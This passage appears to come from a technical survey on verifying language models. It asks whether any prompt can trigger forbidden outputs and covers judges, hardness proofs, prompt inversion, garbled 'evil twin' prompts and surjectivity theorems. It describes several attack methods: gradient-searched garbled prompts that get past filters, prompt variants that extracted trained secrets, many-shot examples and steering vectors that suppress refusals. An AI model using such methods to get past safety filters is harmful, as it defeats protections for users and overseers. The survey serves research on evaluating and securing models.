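The toy network's forbidden set was "0.4 or more", but nobody has a similar formula for "harmful". In practice, the forbidden set is the set of answers flagged by a program, called a judge. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) use three judges in *BEAVER*. One looks for any of 3,294 leaked email addresses, another compares computer code with a list of insecure patterns, and the third is a neural network that scores text for toxicity and flags scores of at least 0.5. They state that their guarantees are relative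 to the judge.

Any calculation that uses a judge gives the preimage of the judge's verdict. Suppose 1,000 prompts out of a million produce harmful answers, and the judge flags 95 percent of harmful answers and 1 percent of harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with a harmful answer | 950 | 50 |
| Prompts with a harmless answer | 9,990 | 989,010 |

A flawless calculation would list 10,940 prompts. Fewer than 9 percent of them lead to harm, and the list omits 50 harmful prompts. If the developer retrained the model until the list was empty, those 50 might still lead to harm.

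Judges that follow exact rules make mistakes too. Feng and Stiller taught models made-up 16-character secrets and used a judge that checks whether the answer contains the secret, either verbatim or in base64, a common encoding. A model that spelled the secret backward would pass. The judge would also report a leak if the model merely repeated a secret from the prompt, so the researchers excluded prompts that contained the secret.

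### How hard the general problem is

Several proofs show that the problem itself is hard for transformers in general, so these obstacles may not be due only to the lack of a good method.

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether any input to an encoder, which reads a text and returns a single output, gives a chosen output, that is, whether the output's preimage is non-empty. No algorithm can always answer this question for an idealised class of encoders when inputs can be any length. Limiting the input length makes the question decidable, since one can try every input, but it remains NP-complete or harder. Restricting the arithmetic to a fixed number of bits also makes it decidable, though still very hard in the worst case.

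*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) shows how long the shortest triggering input can be for transformers in which each position attends to exactly one other position. The shortest input that a small network of this type accepts can be doubly exponentially long, meaning that its length grows like 2 to the power 2ᴺ, where N is the network's size. For N = 10, that number has 309 digits. Testing every prompt of practical length on such a network would find no triggering input, even though the preimage is not empty.

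Feng and Stiller locate part of the border between easy and hard cases. Consider a model with a single attention step, whose output is

f = β + (b₁v₁ + … + bₙvₙ) / (b₁ + … + bₙ)

Here β is a constant, and bᵢ and vᵢ are the attention weight (before normalising) and the value contributed by the token at position i. Suppose that outputs of zero or more are forbidden. All the b's are positive, so multiplying by their sum does not change the sign of f, and the condition becomes

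b₁(v₁ + β) + … + bₙ(vₙ + β) ≥ 0

Each term depends on only one token, so choosing the token with the largest term at each position gives the prompt with the largest total. With 100 positions and 50,000 tokens, this takes five million evaluations, even though there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts. If that largest total is negative, the preimage is empty.

The shortcut fails once a second attention layer follows the first, because each term in the second layer may depend on the whole prompt. Feng and Stiller prove that even with two such layers of one attention unit each, certifying that no prompt triggers the forbidden output is co-NP-complete. A triggering prompt can be checked quickly once found, though finding it may take a long search. If no such prompt exists, there may be no short proof of that. As with ReLU networks, these results concern the worst case.

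### What researchers had proved by 2026

*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) reports only a few known works on verifying transformers. Those that bound the network's calculations still deal with small models and small changes to one input.

Liu and colleagues verified ten encoders that classify reviews as positive or negative. The standard ones had one to six layers, and the others were versions of TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. Each task was to prove that the label would not change when the embedding of one word moved within a small distance and the rest of the sentence stayed fixed. On six-layer models, their method certified distances up to 3.6 times as large as an earlier method did. On one set of reviews, their method took an average of 16 minutes per task, compared with 11 seconds for the earlier one.

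Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested image classifiers that had a single attention layer. The percentages below are the shares of images whose label provably stayed correct when every pixel could change by the stated amount. The digit percentages are out of the images the model originally classified correctly, and the clothing percentages are out of all images.

| Task | Change per pixel | Standard bounds | With the exact softmax step |
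|---|---|---|---|
| Telling 0 from 1 | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| Telling 0 from 1 | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| Telling 0 from 1 | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| All ten digits | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| All ten digits | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Ten kinds of clothing | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |

The exact step helps considerably, but going from two digits to ten removes most of the guarantees. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that linear bounds scale to networks with millions of neurons, though they too become loose as the permitted changes grow. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses such bounds to prove that a small part of a network behaves like the whole over a range of inputs, but its experiments cover only vision models.

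Researchers prove other kinds of results for large language models. Some guarantees cover a filter placed around the model, and others are statistical statements about a distribution of prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues prove bounds on q(p) for one prompt at a time. Their program, BEAVER, builds a tree of possible answers. At each step it takes the most probable unfinished answer, runs the model once and adds every possible next token. The judge classifies each answer once it is complete. The total probability of the flagged answers is a proven lower bound on q(p), and adding the probability of everything still unresolved gives a proven upper bound. Once the lower bound exceeds 10 percent, the prompt is proven to be a triggering input for τ = 0.1.

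They applied BEAVER to five models with 4 billion to 70 billion weights. On 300 prompts designed to elicit toxic text, it proved that 279 were triggering inputs for Llama-3.3-70B and that one was not, and left 20 undecided. For Qwen3-4B, it proved that 54 were triggering inputs and that 142 were not, and left 104 undecided. Each prompt took about two minutes. The answers were at most 32 tokens long, roughly a sentence or two, and the number of branches grows quickly with answer length.

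BEAVER decides whether a given prompt belongs to the preimage, which is far easier than finding the preimage. If the input domain is small enough, though, a tester can check every prompt. Feng and Stiller did this with greedy decoding for models with 8 billion and 32 billion weights. The models had learned the made-up secrets and then been trained to refuse requests for them. Feng and Stiller combined eight roles, eight requests, eight output formats and eight kinds of pressure into 4,096 prompts for each secret. In 30 of 48 cases, at least one prompt made the model reveal the secret. In 13 of those 30, at most seven prompts did. A tester who tried 256 prompts at random would, on average, miss the leak in 41 percent of the 30 cases.

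For the other 18 cases, the preimage within the 4,096 prompts is empty when the model processes the prompts one at a time. When the researchers ran the prompts in groups of eight, one of the 18 cases produced a leak. Across all 48 cases, 2,658 combinations of secret and prompt leaked in at least one of the two modes, and 342 of them leaked in only one. Repeating the one-at-a-time runs in the same order reproduced every answer exactly. The weights and prompts were the same in both modes, so a certificate of an empty preimage must specify both the model and how the software runs it.

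## Distinct prompts, distinct internal states, shared outputs

Many prompts lead a language model to the same next token, but the model loses almost no information about the prompt until it picks that token. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that for almost every setting of the weights, two different prompts never give the same final hidden state at the last position, so the map from prompts to these hidden states is injective.

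### Why two prompts almost never share a hidden state

A miniature model has a vocabulary of two numbers, 1 and 2. It reads two tokens, x1 and x2, and computes the state w·x1 + v·x2 from two weights, w and v. The prompts (1, 2) and (2, 1) give the same state only if w + 2v = 2w + v, which means w = v. The weights that satisfy this equation form a line in the plane of all possible weights. The four possible prompts form six pairs, and each pair gives the same state only when the weights lie on a particular line. Lines have no area, so weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution fall on one of them with probability zero.

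The proof for transformers follows the same pattern. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their final hidden states is a *real-analytic* function of the weights, meaning that a convergent power series equals it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. A single setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different final hidden states rules out the first possibility.

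For any two different prompts, Nikolaou and colleagues construct by hand a setting of the weights that gives them different final states. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, they switch off all the layers, so the final state is the last token's embedding plus a vector that marks its position. If the prompts differ only earlier, they make one attention unit attend almost entirely to the first position where the prompts differ and copy information about that token to the last position. There are finitely many pairs of prompts up to a given length, so their collision sets still have no volume when combined.

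If the starting weights come from a continuous distribution, the probability that training moves them onto one of these sets is zero after any finite number of steps. A step of gradient descent moves the weights from θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training loss and η is the step size. Nikolaou and colleagues show that such a step can stretch and bend the space of weights but cannot flatten a region that has volume into one that has none, so the probability of a collision stays at zero.

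### What the proof assumes

The proof requires the network's activation functions to be real-analytic. This excludes ReLU, because an analytic function cannot be flat on one side of a point and rise on the other. If the miniature model applied ReLU to its state, all four prompts would give 0 whenever both weights were negative, which is true on a quarter of the weight plane. Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 language models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that all use analytic functions. These functions meet the proof's requirement, but their smoothness rules out the exact polytope method.

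The theorem applies only when the starting weights are random and training consists of ordinary gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Someone could still build a model with collisions on purpose, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the theorem to every layer but notes that some common training practices, such as clipping gradients and computing updates at low precision, fall outside this kind of proof.

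The theorem also assumes that the model computes with real numbers, which can have unlimited digits. A computer stores only a fixed number of digits, so collisions are unavoidable for long prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, a hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits each, that allows at most 2^65,536 states. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than that, so some of them must share a state, and the model accepts much longer prompts. Injectivity therefore holds exactly only for an idealised version of the model, and experiments have to show how closely the real model matches it.

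### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues drew 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages and computer code and compared the final-position states of every pair, about 5 billion in all. They counted two states as a collision if the distance between them was below 0.000001, and found no collisions in any layer of any model they tested, including models from the GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama, Mistral and Phi families. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest states were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. The closest pairs they inspected in Llama and Mistral were nearly identical pieces of Python code, typically differing only in a few blank lines at the end.

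Randomly chosen prompts usually differ greatly, so the researchers also looked where collisions seemed most likely. They took the ten prompts whose states were closest to another prompt's, extended each with every token in the vocabulary, and compared the resulting states. For Gemma 3 1B, they compared 343 billion pairs and again found no collisions. The tests show that collisions are rare among prompts of these kinds, but they covered only a tiny share of all pairs and can't rule out collisions elsewhere. The storage limit guarantees that some long prompts collide.

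Collisions appear when the hidden states are rounded coarsely enough. Von Strauss stored the states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a sample of up to 100,000 prompts and rounded each number. All the states remained distinct at 8 bits per number, but at 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of prompts collided, mostly in the deeper layers.

Von Strauss also derives how fine the rounding must be to guarantee that no collisions occur. Rounding to steps of size δ moves each number by at most δ/2, so it moves a state of d numbers by at most √d·δ/2. Two states that are at least m apart cannot merge if each moves by less than m/2, so it is enough that

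δ < m/√d

For Llama's states of 4,096 numbers each, the quantization step must be smaller than 1/64 of the smallest distance between two states. Four bits give only about 16 levels for a layer's whole range, and a few extreme values can stretch that range and make every step larger.

This result is consistent with another test by Nikolaou and colleagues, who rounded the *weights* to 4 bits and found no collisions. Rounding the weights changes the states slightly, but the model can still compute them to high precision, whereas rounding the states themselves removes that precision.

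### Recovering a prompt from its hidden states

If every prompt has its own hidden state, someone who has the state should be able to work out the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SIPIT, which needs the model's weights and the hidden states at every position in one layer. In these models, the state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. SIPIT therefore recovers the prompt from left to right:

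1. It tries tokens in the first position until the model computes the recorded first state.
2. It keeps that token and tries tokens in the second position until the second state matches.
3. It continues in the same way to the end of the prompt.

For a 20-token prompt and GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, this takes at most about a million trials, although there are around 10⁹⁴ possible prompts. SIPIT usually needs far fewer because it uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. In a test on GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 prompts of 20 tokens exactly, including ten random strings of tokens, in 28 seconds on average. Trying the tokens in random order also worked but took about 65 minutes per prompt. Errors in the recorded states don't affect the result if they are less than half the distance to the nearest alternative state.

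Anyone who stores or leaks these hidden states is therefore storing or leaking the user's text. The theorem implies that the last position's state alone identifies the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for recovering the prompt from that state to future work.

Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, suggests that recovering a prompt from a model's internal state will be difficult. Badger trained decoders to reconstruct texts of up to 512 tokens from a small transformer's final hidden state at the last position. When the transformer had been trained to predict the next token, the decoder identified 5.0 percent of the tokens, barely more than the 4.7 percent for an untrained transformer. When the transformer had been trained to store its input, the decoder identified 33.5 percent. Badger argues that predicting the next token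 usually requires only a few of the earlier tokens, so training does little to make a model keep the rest in an accessible form. A stronger decoder might do better, since each of these had only about a day of computing time. But distinct prompts can produce distinct states, as the theorem requires, without the difference being usable in practice to recover the prompts.

### Where prompts begin to share an output

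*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extends the injectivity theorem from hidden states to the full list of next-token probabilities. The proof keeps the original assumptions, including unlimited precision, and only has to add, for any two different prompts, a setting of the weights that gives them different lists. Two different prompts therefore almost surely give different probabilities, though the difference may appear only after many decimal places.

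The information that distinguishes the prompts is lost when the model chooses a token. If one prompt gives "dog" a probability of 0.91 and another gives it 0.93, greedy decoding produces "dog" for both. Nikolaou and colleagues tested a case like this with 10,000 different Wikipedia extracts, each followed by the same request to complete the sentence about the quick brown fox. The next token was always "dog". In Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest final hidden states were still 6.2 apart, about ten times the distance between the closest pair in the main test.

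Many prompts must share the same next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, prompts of ten tokens, but only 50,000 possible next tokens. On average, each token is the greedy choice for about 2 × 10⁴² of these prompts. Each possible five-token answer has fewer prompts, but still about 3 × 10²³ on average. These averages include strings that the model rarely or never produces, so common answers have even more prompts.

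The fibres of a language model therefore depend on what one counts as its output. In the idealised model, the fibre of a hidden state or of a full list of probabilities contains at most one prompt, while the fibre of a greedy token is usually enormous. Two prompts with the same answer usually still differ inside the model, unlike Cakiroglu and colleagues' paired images, so a monitor with access to the hidden states could in principle distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one. Badger's results show that it may not be able to do so for every detail of a long prompt.

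### Unintelligible prompts with familiar answers

Prompts that share an answer need not resemble each other or make sense to a person. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) searched for nonsensical prompts that have nearly the same effect as ordinary ones. They had the model Vicuna-7B write 100 answers to each of 100 ordinary instructions. For each instruction, they then looked for another prompt that made those answers as probable as possible, using gradients to guide changes to one token at a time. The search worked best when it started from GPT-4's guess at the original instruction.

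For "Describe the star formation process", the search produced a garbled string containing "bundcules", "of stars" and "efect". GPT-4's guess was "What leads to the creation of new stars?" The two were compared using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which here measures how much less probable the original prompt's answers become, on a logarithmic scale, when another prompt replaces it. The divergence was 4.4 for the garbled string and 16.3 for GPT-4's question. If the logarithms are natural, a typical answer became about 80 times less probable with the garbled string and about 12 million times less probable with the question. Across the 100 instructions, the garbled prompt was closer to the original than GPT-4's guess in 92 percent of comparisons.

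Many of these "evil twins" also worked on models not used to find them. When GPT-4 rated the responses on a three-level scale, it gave the highest rating to 75 of 100 from Gemini Pro, 62 from GPT-4 itself and 36 from Claude 3 Haiku. A filter that looks for recognisable harmful requests could therefore miss a garbled version that has much the same effect, even if the attacker found it on a different model.

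The divergence was small but never zero for the twins, as expected if different prompts give different probabilities. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) more strictly required the garbled prompt to produce exactly the same text under greedy decoding, so both prompts in each pair lie in the same fibre. For example, an ordinary passage introducing a critic's review and a string of fragments including "Ryan" and "critics" both led Pythia-6.9B to write "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing."

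They collected 208 such pairs for this model, each with a garbled prompt of ten tokens, and found similar patterns in five other models. They discarded the searches that failed, so the collection does not show how often a twin exists. It does show how many more prompts surround each one that the search finds:

- About 20 percent of the tokens were unnecessary, and the researchers could delete them without changing the continuation.
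- Of the remaining tokens, 76.4 percent had at least one substitute among 10,000 common tokens that left the continuation unchanged.
- Each token had 303 substitutes on average, but half of the tokens had 15 or fewer.
- The last token could almost never be replaced, and it usually formed a natural link to the first word of the continuation.

After the deletions, a prompt had about eight tokens left. Each had 303 substitutes, so roughly 2,400 variants differ from the prompt in one token and produce the same text. Changing several tokens at once may produce many more, but the experiment did not test this. Some substitutes were related in meaning to the original, such as "Irish" for "Ireland", but tokens with many substitutes could often be replaced with unrelated word fragments or digits.

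A garbled prompt may match the original only on the kind of output used to find it. Hu and colleagues instructed a model to love a particular animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then used several methods to search for a prompt that would make those numbers probable. Three gradient-based methods found gibberish prompts that made the numbers more probable than they were with no prompt. But when asked for its favourite animal, the model named the right one only 7 to 9 percent of the time with these prompts, compared with 98 percent with the original instruction and 4 percent with no prompt.

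### Why inversion does not list the triggering inputs

SIPIT seems to offer a way around the blocked layer-by-layer calculation. The final hidden states that lead to a forbidden token form a known region, like the wedge for "fire" in the previous section. If SIPIT could convert each state in that region into its prompt, it would produce a complete list of the inputs that trigger the token.

However, SIPIT needs a state that some prompt has produced, and prompts produce almost none of the points in the region. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves a related result for *activation steering*, in which researchers change a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its hidden states. Almost surely, no prompt produces the resulting states. A steering experiment can therefore show that a hidden state leads to a forbidden answer without showing that any prompt could produce that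 state.

A tester who gave SIPIT an arbitrary point from the region would also have to invent the states at all earlier positions, because SIPIT needs them and the region specifies only the final position's state. The invented states would almost certainly match no token.

One can find the points that belong to prompts by running the model on every prompt and recording the results. But this already shows which prompts trigger the forbidden token, so there is no need to invert anything. At a million prompts per second, running all ten-token prompts would take about 3 × 10³³ years.

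Injectivity does not shorten the list either. A few inequalities can describe infinitely many triggering inputs in a small ReLU network, but in the idealised language model each triggering prompt has its own hidden state, so there are as many states to find as prompts. SIPIT can identify the prompt behind an incident if someone recorded the hidden states at the time, but those records do not reveal the other prompts that would have produced the same answer.

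## Whether every forbidden output has a triggering input

The previous methods cannot list the prompts that trigger a forbidden output, but whether any such prompts exist is a separate question. If a network is surjective, at least one input produces each possible output, including the forbidden ones. Two recent theorems about transformers seem to conflict on this question. One is that transformers can produce any output, and the other is that they cannot produce most long texts.

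### Why a normalised block can reach every output

Most current transformers are built from blocks of the form

g(x) = x + f(N(x))

Here N is a normalisation step that rescales its input to a limited size, and f is either attention or a small ordinary network. The residual connection adds the original x back at the end. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that every block of this form is surjective if f is continuous. The proof has four steps:

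1. Normalised vectors all lie within a fixed distance of the origin. Since f is continuous, the length of f(N(x)) has some upper limit M that holds for every x.
2. Choose any target output y. An input x produces it exactly when x = y − f(N(x)). Call the right-hand side F(x).
3. F(x) is never longer than the length of y plus M, so F maps every ball at least that large into itself.
4. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a ball into itself leaves at least one point where it was. At that point x = F(x), so g(x) = y.

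A block that handles single numbers shows how this works. Layer normalisation would turn every single number into the same value, so take the function tanh instead, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Some networks use it for normalisation, and the proof covers it too. Let

g(x) = x − 4·tanh(x)

The second term is never larger than 4, so M = 4. To get an output of 10, we need x = 10 + 4·tanh(x). The right-hand side always lies between 6 and 14, so there must be a solution in that range, at about x = 14. An output of 0 has three inputs: 0, roughly 4 and roughly −4. The block is therefore surjective but not injective.

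The theorem holds for all weights, so training cannot remove this property from such a block. However, the theorem requires an unlimited input domain. Every input that produces y lies within a distance M of y, so extreme outputs need extreme inputs. If x must stay between −2 and 2, the outputs of g stay between about −2.15 and 2.15, so a forbidden set of "3 or more" has no triggering inputs.

### Parts that cannot reach every output

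Without the normalisation and the residual connection, the same parts may be unable to produce some outputs. Jiang and Haghtalab call a type of network "almost always surjective" if, for almost all weights, almost every output has an input that produces it. "Almost" here means all except a set with zero volume.

| Part | Almost always surjective? |
|---|---|
| Any continuous step with normalisation before it and a residual connection around it | yes, and without exceptions |
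| Linear attention of the "retention" type, which has no softmax | yes |
| Plain softmax attention | no |
| Two-layer network with ReLU or GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU | no |

A "no" means that a sizeable share of the possible weights leaves some outputs unreachable, though other weights may make every output reachable. If all the weights leading to one output of the two-layer ReLU network are positive, that output can't fall below its constant term, because ReLU values are never negative. Forets and Schilling's approximation of a parabola never returned a negative number for the same reason.

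Softmax attention can fail because its output is a weighted average. Take two positions with one number each, and weights for which the score between inputs a and b is −a·b. If the first input is 0, the first output is 0, and for a second input a the second output is

a·e^(−a²) / (1 + e^(−a²))

As a grows, its weight in the average shrinks much faster than a increases. The second output therefore never exceeds about 0.28, so no inputs produce the outputs (0, 1). With normalisation and a residual connection, the same attention step can produce them.

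Retention has no averaging step to limit the output. In the one-number case, the first output is a constant times the cube of the first input, and a cube can take any real value.

### Transformers, diffusion models and robots

A chain of surjective steps is surjective. GPT-style transformers alternate attention with small networks and normalise before each. Jiang and Haghtalab therefore conclude that any list of final hidden states comes from some list of input vectors.

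For an input to trigger a token, some hidden state must also give that token the highest score. In the earlier vocabulary of "yes" (2, 0), "no" (0, 2) and "fire" (−1, −1), the hidden state (−10, −10) gives "fire" a score of 20 and the other two −20. Now add a fourth token, "smoke", with the output vector (0.2, 0.2). Its score always equals 0.3 times the score of "yes", plus 0.3 times that of "no", plus 0.4 times that of "fire". A weighted average can't exceed the largest of the scores it combines, so "smoke" never wins outright and greedy decoding can avoid it. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched 150 public language and translation models for such tokens and found them in 13. Even in those models the tokens were very infrequent, so this exception prevents few forbidden outputs.

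Diffusion models generate an image by starting from random noise and repeatedly adding a correction that a network computes. The network usually begins with a normalisation step, so each round has the form x + f(N(x)). If the model adds no fresh noise along the way, every image has some starting noise that leads to it. But that starting noise may look nothing like ordinary random noise, and then only someone who can choose the starting point would ever produce the image.

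Jiang and Haghtalab study a published design for a walking humanoid robot in which a transformer chooses each action from past observations and actions. They prove that for almost any sequence of actions, some sequence of observations produces it. They choose the observations one at a time, keeping the earlier ones fixed. They suggest that an attacker could play the robot a video clip. However, the theorem allows observations of any size, while a real camera or joint sensor has a limited range. As with the block g, that limit might make some actions unreachable.

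### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem is about vectors. Someone who runs an openly available model on their own computer can feed it any vectors they like, but someone using a chat window can only enter tokens. Jiang and Haghtalab state that their results therefore do not directly cover attacks through prompts.

In the theorem, every output position also has its own input vector. In ordinary use, the model generates an answer step by step, and the user doesn't control the inputs at later positions. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that surjectivity fails in one version of this process, where the model's last output vector becomes its next input. A stack of blocks can move a vector only a limited distance, so the model can never produce a second output far from the first. Language models instead feed back the embedding of the chosen token, so this proof doesn't determine which texts they can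 generate either.

The theorem also doesn't show how hard it is to find a triggering input. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but doesn't give a fast way to find it. Jiang and Haghtalab add that worst-case hardness offers little protection, because an attacker needs to succeed only sometimes. They also point out that the attacker has to know the target output. Making a model repeat a known harmful text reveals nothing new, but making it begin an answer in a certain way may lead it to supply the rest. The danger is greater with a robot or drone, since an attacker may know exactly which movement would cause damage.

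A search by gradient descent found inputs for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by adjusting one vector at a time from left to right until the output at that position matched the target. The targets were 20 sentences of 7 to 37 words from *New York Times* articles published in 2025, and 25 strings of up to 50 random vocabulary items. The search succeeded for all 45 and took about ten seconds per token. The 37-word sentence could not have been in GPT-2's training data, so a model's ability to output a sentence does not prove that the model memorised it. The search could adjust as many vectors as the target had tokens, and the model produced all the tokens in a single run instead of one after another.

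### Counting the texts a prompt can reach

Meyer and colleagues study step-by-step generation on a machine with limited precision. They call a text *accessible* if some prompt makes the model generate it under greedy decoding. The prompt can consist of any vectors, as long as their entries stay within a fixed range. They prove that prompts of a given length can reach at most

(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

different texts of any chosen length. The symbols are:

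- m, the number of vectors in the prompt
- d, the number of entries in each vector
- r, the largest size of an entry, so that all entries lie between −r and r
- ε, the precision, or the smallest difference between two entries that the model can detect

The proof counts distinguishable prompts. A prompt has dm entries, each with at most 1 + 2r/ε distinguishable values, so there are at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) distinguishable prompts. Greedy decoding gives each one a single continuation, so the model can't produce more continuations than that.

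For the one-number block g, suppose inputs lie between −10 and 10 and the precision is 0.5. Then r = 10, and there are 41 distinguishable inputs. A vocabulary of three tokens gives 81 possible four-token answers, so at least 40 of them are inaccessible.

Write |V| for the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Some texts of n tokens must be inaccessible once

n > m · d · ln(1 + 2r/ε) / ln|V|

For Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million weights, d is 768, r is about 63.6 and the vocabulary has 50,304 tokens. Meyer and colleagues set ε to 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001, which gives a limit of roughly 836 output tokens per prompt vector. Each token beyond the limit divides the maximum share of texts that are accessible by 50,304, so at ten tokens past it, at most about one text in 10⁴⁷ is accessible.

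The limit is much stricter for real tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰ possible ten-token prompts and 50,000²⁰ possible twenty-token answers. However good the model is, ten-token prompts can reach at most about one in 10⁴⁷ of those answers.

To test their limit, Meyer and colleagues froze a model's weights and used gradients to look for a prompt of one to five vectors that would make it generate an exact target text. They used models from the Pythia, Qwen-2.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 families, with 20 targets for each combination of text length and prompt length. Some targets were passages from books, and others were random tokens. For a given prompt length, nearly every search succeeded up to a certain text length, beyond which the success rate fell sharply. The text length at which half of the searches succeeded grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of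 vectors. The searches succeeded on longer texts when the targets were book passages, probably because the model can predict part of a natural text by itself.

Across seven models, the theoretical limit on tokens per vector was 7.8 to 20.4 times the measured limit for book passages. For Pythia-160M, this implies about 90 tokens per vector in practice. Part of the gap exists because real hidden states fill only a small part of the available space and tokens take up very unequal shares of it. In Pythia-410M, the line break alone took up about 21 percent of the estimated volume, while most tokens in most models had tiny regions. Allowing for both effects reduced the ratio to between 4.6 and 10.8. Some of the remaining gap may come from the search, since gradient descent can miss a suitable prompt.

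Meyer and colleagues also prove that a transformer can generate only finitely many texts even if prompts can be of any length. This proof needs a stronger assumption, that the model can distinguish only finitely many kinds of prompt. They suggest a weaker replacement, that deleting or duplicating a small enough fraction of a prompt's tokens never affects the model. Even that is doubtful, because deleting a single "not" can reverse a long instruction. The resulting limit on text length is also too large to matter in practice. For Pythia-160M, it is a number with roughly 4,000 digits.

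One experiment offered as evidence for a limit of this kind trained models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens, then tested them on longer ones. Accuracy was near 100 percent for short strings, then dropped abruptly as length increased. But the models may have failed on long strings because they were never trained on them. The test also used only one prompt per string, so it doesn't rule out that another prompt would have worked.

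### Steered states without a prompt

The April 2026 paper *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* studies which hidden states, rather than which texts, prompts made of real tokens can produce. Only finitely many prompts exist up to a given length, so the states they produce are isolated points. Activation steering adds a vector to one of these states, and the result matches a prompt only if it exactly equals another of them.

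In the miniature model from the previous section, the prompt (x1, x2) has the state w·x1 + v·x2. Adding a number s to the state of (1, 1) gives the state of (2, 1) only if s equals w exactly, and a random s has probability zero of doing so. The paper extends this argument to transformers in three theorems:

- A steering vector drawn at random almost surely gives a state that no prompt produces.
- The same is true of the vectors researchers normally use, which are the difference between the average states of two sets of prompts. Each set needs at least two prompts, because with one prompt on each side, adding the difference to one state would give exactly the other.
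- Someone could choose a vector on purpose so that the steered state matches a real prompt at one position. The two would then almost surely differ at the next position.

The experiments applied two steering vectors to three models with up to about one billion weights. One vector suppressed refusals and the other gave the model an "evil" persona. SIPIT, the algorithm that recovers prompts from hidden states, succeeded on the ordinary states but found no match for the steered ones, even at the first token. When the researchers instead took the nearest token at each position, they usually recovered the original prompt, and the model answered it as usual.

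Even if no prompt can produce a particular hidden state, a prompt may still produce the same answer through a different state. In another test, the researchers put up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before a new one. With 32 or more examples, one of the models often stopped refusing, as it had under steering, yet its hidden states were further from the steered states than without any examples. The theorems also don't cover rounding or near-matches. A prompt whose state is close to a steered state could lead to the same next token.

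### Why the theorems do not contradict each other

The results differ in which inputs they allow, how precise the arithmetic is and what they count as an output.

| Source | Inputs | Arithmetic | Output | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and Haghtalab | any vectors, one per output position | exact | a list of final hidden states from one run | every list has an input |
| Meyer and colleagues | m vectors of limited size | limited precision | an exact text, generated step by step | most texts far above the length limit are inaccessible |
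| *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* | real prompts | exact | an exact steered hidden state | almost surely no prompt produces it |

The block g can illustrate all of these. Suppose its vocabulary is "stay", "turn" and "dive", with embeddings of −2, 1 and 5, and "dive" is forbidden. The model outputs "turn" if the state is negative, "stay" if it is at least 0 but below 3, and "dive" if it is 3 or more.

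| Prompt | Embedding | State | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stay" | −2 | 1.86 | "stay" |
| "turn" | 1 | −2.05 | "turn" |
| "dive" | 5 | 1.00 | "stay" |

If an embedding can be any number, every state has an input that produces it, and embeddings of about 7 or more make the model output "dive". No word has an embedding that large, so the forbidden output has triggering vectors but no triggering prompt. Adding 0.5 to the state of "stay" gives 2.36, which no word produces, although the output is still "stay". Adding 1.5 gives 3.36 and makes the model output "dive". If the vocabulary also contained a word with an embedding of 8, that word would be a triggering prompt, but the block would still be surjective and almost every steered state would still match no word.

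The GPT-2 demonstration is also compatible with the limit on accessible texts, because it used one vector per token, and the searches on Pythia-160M suggest that a single vector can often control about 90 tokens.

### Whether a particular harmful text has a prompt

None of these theorems can settle whether every forbidden output of a real model has a triggering input. Surjectivity guarantees that some list of input vectors produces the output, but those vectors may not match any tokens. The theorems on steering are about exact hidden states, and many other states lead to the same text.

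The count shows that most long texts are inaccessible from short prompts, but not which ones. Most of the texts it counts are random strings of tokens, while harmful texts are usually ordinary prose, which was easier to reach in the experiments. If the prompt can be longer than the text, the count may not rule out any texts. There are far more 100-token prompts than 20-token texts, so every 20-token text could have a prompt that produces it. A forbidden set has a triggering input if any of its many wordings is accessible.

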